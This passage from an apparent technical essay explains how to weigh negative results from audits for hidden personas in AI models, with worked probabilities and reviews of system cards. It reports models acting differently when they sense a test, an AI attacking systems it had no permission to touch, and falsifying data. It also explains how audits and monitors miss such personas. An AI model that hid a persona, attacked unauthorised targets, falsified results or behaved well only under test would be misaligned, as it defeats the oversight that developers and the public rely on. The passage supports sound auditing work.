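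The existing tests are small. Even if all five matched pairs count as successful detections, they support a detection rate of only 55% or more, and only for limited-parameter fine-tuning and similar behaviours. Using several methods together raises the false-alarm rate, as searching for several personas does, so the auditor also has to test the combination. A negative result from a new method should not lower the detection limit that the auditor reports until the method has passed such tests with its own clean controls and planted personas.

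## Weighing a negative result and stating what it rules out

An auditor who knows an audit's detection rate and false-alarm rate can calculate how much a negative result should lower the probability that a model has a hidden persona. The calculation also needs the probability before the audit, which must come from another source.

### The likelihood ratio

Let *D* be the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. A model with the persona gets a negative result with probability 1 − *D*, and a clean model gets one with probability 1 − *F*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

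$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-D}{1-F}.$$

The odds are the probability that the model has the persona divided by the probability that it is clean, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A negative result multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a negative result if the model has the persona divided by the probability of one if the model is clean. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, this ratio is 0.05/0.97, so a negative result cuts the odds to about a twentieth of their previous value.

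When *D* and *F* are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that draws harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and also from 90% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, that failure was equally likely whether the model was unsafe or acceptable. The same is true of an audit that hardly ever raises an alarm. For the auditor who sent no probes about inheritance, both rates were 3%, so a negative result is no evidence for or against the inheritance persona.

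Success against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a campaign informative. In another of Kaur's examples, one campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, and a single failure cuts the odds by a factor of 9. A second campaign succeeds against 90% and 85%, and even five independent failures cut the odds by only 7.6. Anyone who published just the success rate against unsafe models would give the same figure for both. (Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them.)

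The verdict also leaves out the number of flags, which is itself evidence. In the invented audit with unchecked flags, 5 flags and 9 flags both count as negative. Finding 5 flags cuts the odds of a persona that shows in 2.7% of replies by a factor of about 150, because such a persona would usually produce far more. Finding 9 cuts those odds by only about a third.

### One familiar and one unfamiliar persona

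Suppose that the invented audit has a detection rate of 95% for familiar personas. The auditor has also tested it on families of personas left out when writing the probes, and it detected 12% of those. Before the audit, the auditor thinks that the model has a 5% chance of having a familiar persona and a 5% chance of having an unfamiliar one. Out of 10,000 models like this, the audit would leave the following:

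| | Models before the audit | Share flagged | Models with a negative result | Share of all negative results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar persona | 500 | 95% | 25 | 0.3% |
| Unfamiliar persona | 500 | 12% | 440 | 4.8% |
| No hidden persona | 9,000 | 3% | 8,730 | 94.9% |

A negative result lowers the total probability of a hidden persona from 10% to 5.1%. Unfamiliar personas account for about 95% of the remaining probability, and their own probability has barely changed. Improving the audit's detection of familiar personas from 95% to 100% would lower the total only to 4.8%, while raising the detection rate for unfamiliar personas from 12% to 50% would lower it to 3.1%.

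These results depend heavily on the starting probabilities:

| Familiar, before | Unfamiliar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, after | Total, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| 9% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 1.3% | 22.9% | 24.2% |

The first three rows all start from a total of 10%, but the same negative result leaves between 1.5% and 8.4%, depending on the row. In the last row, the probability of an unfamiliar persona rises because the audit has nearly eliminated the familiar persona, so the two remaining possibilities take up almost all of the probability. The evidence against the unfamiliar persona is too weak to offset this.

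The audit data cannot show which row is right, because the replies come from one model and contain no information about how often models trained in this way acquire a persona. An auditor could look at the record of earlier models, but it contains only the personas that somebody discovered, so it probably understates how common the unfamiliar kind is. It is better to publish the likelihood ratio for each kind of persona, about 0.05 and 0.91 here, and let readers apply these ratios to their own starting odds.

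The acceptable remaining odds depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's rule is to release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/*L*, where *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If releasing an unsafe model is ten times as bad, the odds must be at most 0.1. The auditor who started at 5% and 5% had odds of 0.11 before the audit and has 0.053 after it, so the negative result changes the decision from delay to release.

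If releasing a bad model is a hundred times as harmful as needlessly withholding a good one, the odds of a hidden persona must be 0.01 or less, and this audit cannot bring them that low. Even perfect detection of familiar personas would not be enough, because the unfamiliar ones alone leave odds of 0.05. The auditor would have to detect about 88% of unfamiliar personas.

### Proving a herd free of disease

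Vets have a well-established way of drawing conclusions from negative results. To show that a herd is free of an infection, they first choose a design prevalence, the lowest share of infected animals that the survey should be able to detect. They then calculate the survey's sensitivity, the chance that at least one sampled animal would test positive at that prevalence. If no animal tests positive, they combine the sensitivity with the probability of infection before the survey to calculate the probability that the herd is free.

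For example, take a design prevalence of 2% in a large herd, a test that catches 80% of infected animals, and a second test that removes every false positive. The number of animals needed for a sensitivity of 95% comes from

$$(1 - 0.8 \times 0.02)^n = 0.05,$$

which gives 186. This is the same equation as for the hand-checked audit, with animals in place of probes. If the herd had a 10% chance of being infected, 186 negative tests raise the probability of freedom from 90% to 99.4%. If it had a 50% chance, they raise it from 50% to 95.2%.

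An auditor can follow the same steps for a familiar persona. In the earlier case, where each persona had a 5% starting probability of being present, a negative result raises the probability that the model is free of the familiar persona from 95% to 99.7%, but raises it to only 95.2% for the unfamiliar one.

The comparison with a herd fails when choosing a design prevalence. A contagious disease tends to spread once it enters a herd, so vets have a biological reason to expect at least a few per cent of the animals to have it. No similar process keeps a persona above a minimum expression rate, so it can remain confined to one topic for as long as the model is in use.

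Vets can also draw a random sample from a list of the animals in the herd, whereas nobody has a list of all the prompts a model might receive. Vets are looking for a named disease, with a test that other researchers have tried on naturally infected animals. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar persona can only measure the detection rate on planted substitutes, and has to assume that the audit would detect the unfamiliar persona at the same rate.

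A herd certificate becomes less reliable over time because the farmer may buy an infected animal, so vets add the chance of a new infection before they interpret the next survey. Auditors can make the same adjustment, because fine-tuning can introduce a persona after an audit. If an update has a 3% chance of doing so, the 5.1% probability of a hidden persona that remained after the invented audit rises to 7.9% before anyone has tested the new version.

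### Several negative audits

A developer with several negative results for the same model can combine them by multiplying the audits' miss rates, but only if one audit's failure to find a persona does not make another's failure more likely. If two audits each miss 5% of personas and meet this condition, only 0.25% of personas will escape both.

Two audits that share a grader do not miss personas independently. Suppose that 4% of personas are too polite for the grader to recognise and that each audit misses about another 1% by chance. Both audits will then miss about 4.0% of personas, which is 16 times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their 5% miss rates. Ten more audits with the same grader would still miss the polite 4%.

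Shared probes cause the same problem for coverage. Three audits that each detect 12% of unfamiliar personas will together detect only 12% if their probes cover the same topics and so reveal the same personas, but 36% if each audit finds personas that the other two miss. If their successes are independent, they will detect 32%. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore look for an auditor who writes new probes and uses a different grader, even if that auditor's detection rate is somewhat lower.

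Developers can measure how often two audits miss the same models by running both on one set of planted models. If each audit misses 6 of 60 models and their errors are independent, they would both miss 0.6 models on average, a joint miss rate of 1%. If five of the models they miss are the same, the joint rate is about 8%. Each added audit also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, as each added persona does in a search for several. For three independent audits with a 3% false alarm rate each, that chance is 8.7%.

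A model that recognises tests can make very different audits fail together. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy, such as behaving well, whenever it infers that someone is testing it. All the audits then measure the results of that one decision, so adding more audits cannot provide more information than the decision contains.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model and its safety tests, gives a good example of why different tests are useful. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target in a nearby system that it had no permission to attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on such targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, but Astra never did.

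The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also gave Astra difficult hacking problems, but in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions. Still, repeating OpenAI's test with more problems of the same kind could have produced many more zeros without revealing this behaviour.

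### What to report

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a red-team exercise that found nothing. The version below is shorter and adapted to hidden personas. The right-hand column shows how the auditor in the invented case might complete it.

| What to report | Invented audit |
|---|---|
| Persona sought, and source of the prompts | openly malicious persona; everyday requests for advice |
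| Independent probes, and replies to each | 500 probes, one reply each |
| Grader's error rates | recognises 80% of true cases, flags 1% of clean replies |
| Alarm rule, and when it was fixed | 10 unchecked flags; before the audit |
| Number of flags | 5 |
| False-alarm rate, and its source | 3%; calculated and checked on clean controls |
| Detection limit | 2.7% of replies |
| Upper limit on the expression rate, given the result | 1.4% of replies |
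| Planted personas found, by kind | 57 of 60 familiar; 7 of 60 from families left out of the probe set |
| Likelihood ratio of the negative result, by kind | 0.05 familiar; 0.91 unfamiliar |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | none in the replies; reasoning not available |
| Known gaps in coverage | unusual formats, long conversations, specialist legal topics |

Kaur's template also includes a field for harms too rare for any practical test to rule out. There, the evaluator should state that negative results cannot show the harm is absent, and should name the other evidence that the conclusion relies on. A persona auditor could do the same for conditions that no probe covers, for example by citing monitoring after release.

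Evaluators already have the figures for most of Kaur's fields. But in a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials.

The sentence "no hidden persona was found" could appear at the end of three very different audits. In each case, the auditor could replace it with a more precise claim:

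- An auditor who has calculated a detection limit and checked every flag by hand could write: "We confirmed no case of this persona in 500 replies. If it appeared in at least 0.75% of replies to prompts like ours, we had a 95% chance or better of finding it, provided that our grader recognises 80% of cases."
- An auditor who has completed the table above could write: "Our audit raised the alarm on 57 of 60 models with planted personas of the kinds we listed, but on only 7 of 60 with other kinds. The negative result is strong evidence against a persona of the first sort and almost no evidence against the second."
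- An auditor who has tested neither the grader nor the audit could write: "We read the replies to 500 prompts and noticed nothing unusual. We do not know whether we would have noticed a hidden persona, so we draw no conclusion about whether the model has one."

The third auditor's statement may look unhelpful, but it stops readers from treating an untested audit as a successful one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

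In its largest alignment test in the Astra card, OpenAI had Astra produce the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor rated the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with 4 reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. It rated 34 of Astra's turns 3 or higher, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave neither model a 4.

If the tasks count as independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of level-4 flags is about one in 18,000. Turning that into a limit on the rate of misaligned plans requires knowing what fraction of misaligned plans the monitor recognises. OpenAI says the monitor has assigned a 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor, but the card's alignment section does not give the monitor's success rate in those tests. It also does not report how often the full set of alignment tests detects planted personas,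 or how often it raises false alarms on models without them.

The card's section on monitoring comes closer, because OpenAI measures how often monitors correctly identify both bad and good behaviour in tasks where the answer is known. In one test, it told Astra to sabotage the company's systems and hide the sabotage. A specialised monitor that could read everything the model wrote and did caught almost all of the successful attempts. These tests are useful for checking a grader, but they apply to single transcripts in which the model was following an instruction to misbehave. They do not show whether the alignment tests would have led a model with a hidden persona to misbehave.

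OpenAI warns that finding no failures in tests of particular restrictions does not show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere, and AISI says its own evaluations cover a small range of undesired behaviours. The coding tasks also came from inside OpenAI, so they may differ from what outside users ask for. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be under evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations.

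Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. With only 100 runs, the number it used for GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Astra also mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, which amounts to judging the likelihood ratio to be close to 1.

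Anthropic uses its automated behavioural audit partly to rank models. For example, it calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on that audit. Treutlein and colleagues point out that such scores can be used to compare models but have no absolute meaning, because they depend on an arbitrary and deliberately adversarial mix of prompts. An auditor therefore cannot turn a model's improvement over an earlier one into a detection limit.

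Their own experiment with three saboteurs and two benign models does provide detection and false-alarm rates for a light version of the audit. If every possible rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, five correct verdicts would give an expected detection rate of 80% and an expected false-alarm rate of 25%. A negative result would then cut the odds of an overt saboteur to roughly a quarter of what they were. But if both rates were at the unfavourable end of their 95% bounds, a negative result would multiply those odds by 2.8, making sabotage more likely. Applying the experiment to a newer Claude model also requires assuming that the rates carry over.

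For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning. The *Risk Report* dates from August and covers several models. It offers four arguments that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be both pervasive and unknown. Three help to set the starting probability. They concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the training that the covered models received. The fourth relies on the alignment assessment, so it corresponds to the likelihood ratio.

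The report rates such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each argument alone, and as "very unlikely" on all of them together. Combining the arguments adds less if they could all fail for the same reason, and the same is true of combining several audits.

The wording of such conclusions depends a good deal on judgement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from an earlier model "very low, but not completely negligible". An internal team and the evaluation nonprofit METR both agreed with that assessment but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's method for such assessments as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", but tentatively accepts a "low" rating for a later Claude model.

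The August report separately addresses misalignment that appears only in some contexts, a category that would include most hidden personas. For this category, Anthropic claims that the expected harm from unknown severe cases is low, not that such cases are very unlikely to exist. It also lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.
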